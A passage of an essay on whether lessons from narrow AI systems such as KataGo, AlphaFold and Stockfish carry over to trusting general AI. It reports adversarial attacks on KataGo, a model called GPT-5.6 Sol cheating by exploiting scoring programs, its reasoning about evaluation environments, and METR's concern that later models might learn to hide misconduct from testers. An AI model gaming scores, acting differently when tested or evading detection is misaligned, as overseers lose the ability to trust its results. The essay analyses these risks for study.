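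Defenders can also point out that KataGo lost to weak players only after researchers deliberately searched for its faults, whereas a scientist who asks an AI for advice isn't trying to make it fail. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable, and they suggest trying their attack on strong systems in other games and settings.

Tseng and colleagues give reasons to expect robustness to be easier to achieve in Go than in other fields. Go programs outperform people by a huge margin, an attacker can only make legal moves, and training against an opponent should already expose weaknesses. In other fields a system may have to give up some ordinary accuracy to become more robust, but Go doesn't fundamentally require this trade-off. The developers also knew which attack to defend against, and people could explain the defence to novices. If robustness is hard to achieve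 under these conditions, it is unlikely to appear by itself in a language model that accepts almost any text.

General systems also have adversaries, since some people will try to misuse them and need only one method that works. GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating suggests that weaknesses can also be found without a human attacker. When developers reward a model for high scores, training can favour any method that raises the score, including exploits of the scoring program. The test is then in KataGo's position, because training acts as a search for its faults.

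So the reply is right about a player who reviews ordinary games with KataGo, but it is much weaker for general AI. None of this shows that a general system would act against its users, since KataGo was always choosing moves to win, even while it was losing its stones.

### Which premises the narrow systems can test

AlphaFold is the best test of whether people can justify trusting AI when its answers are slow to check, and it partly weakens the pessimists' case. Each protein structure took a long time to measure, but laboratories eventually measured enough of them for blind tests to justify trust in many predictions. The narrow systems are less reassuring about work that nobody ever scores, since KataGo misjudged rings of stones for years before anyone noticed, even though Go is easy to score.

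None of the narrow systems can test the premise about irreversible errors. David Wu could repair KataGo repeatedly because each failure lost only a game. Suppose an error would cost 10,000 times as much as a check that always catches it. Skipping the check then makes sense only if the chance of error is below 1 in 10,000, and by the rule of three, establishing that takes 30,000 trials without a failure. If the error could end the enterprise, a check that always catches it is probably worth any expense, but many plans have no such check.

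The record of the narrow systems gives even less support to the premise that a system behaves the same way in tests as in use. Stockfish runs the same search in a championship as on a player's laptop, and its training gave it no reason to treat them differently. METR observed that GPT-5.6 Sol showed considerable awareness of its situation and reasoned about the evaluation environment. That doesn't prove it behaves worse outside tests. But if a system can recognise a test and has a reason to act differently in one, more tests of the same kind won't reveal the difference.

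Improvements also become harder to interpret. If a new version of Stockfish makes fewer visible errors, players can welcome it. METR found it reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol's misconduct was fairly overt and that OpenAI detected and reported it, because more dangerous tendencies would probably show up too. If future models show much less misconduct, METR says it could become more worried, since they might have learned to avoid detection. It thinks ordinary tests before release can't settle this, and that testers would need deep access to the developer's internal systems.
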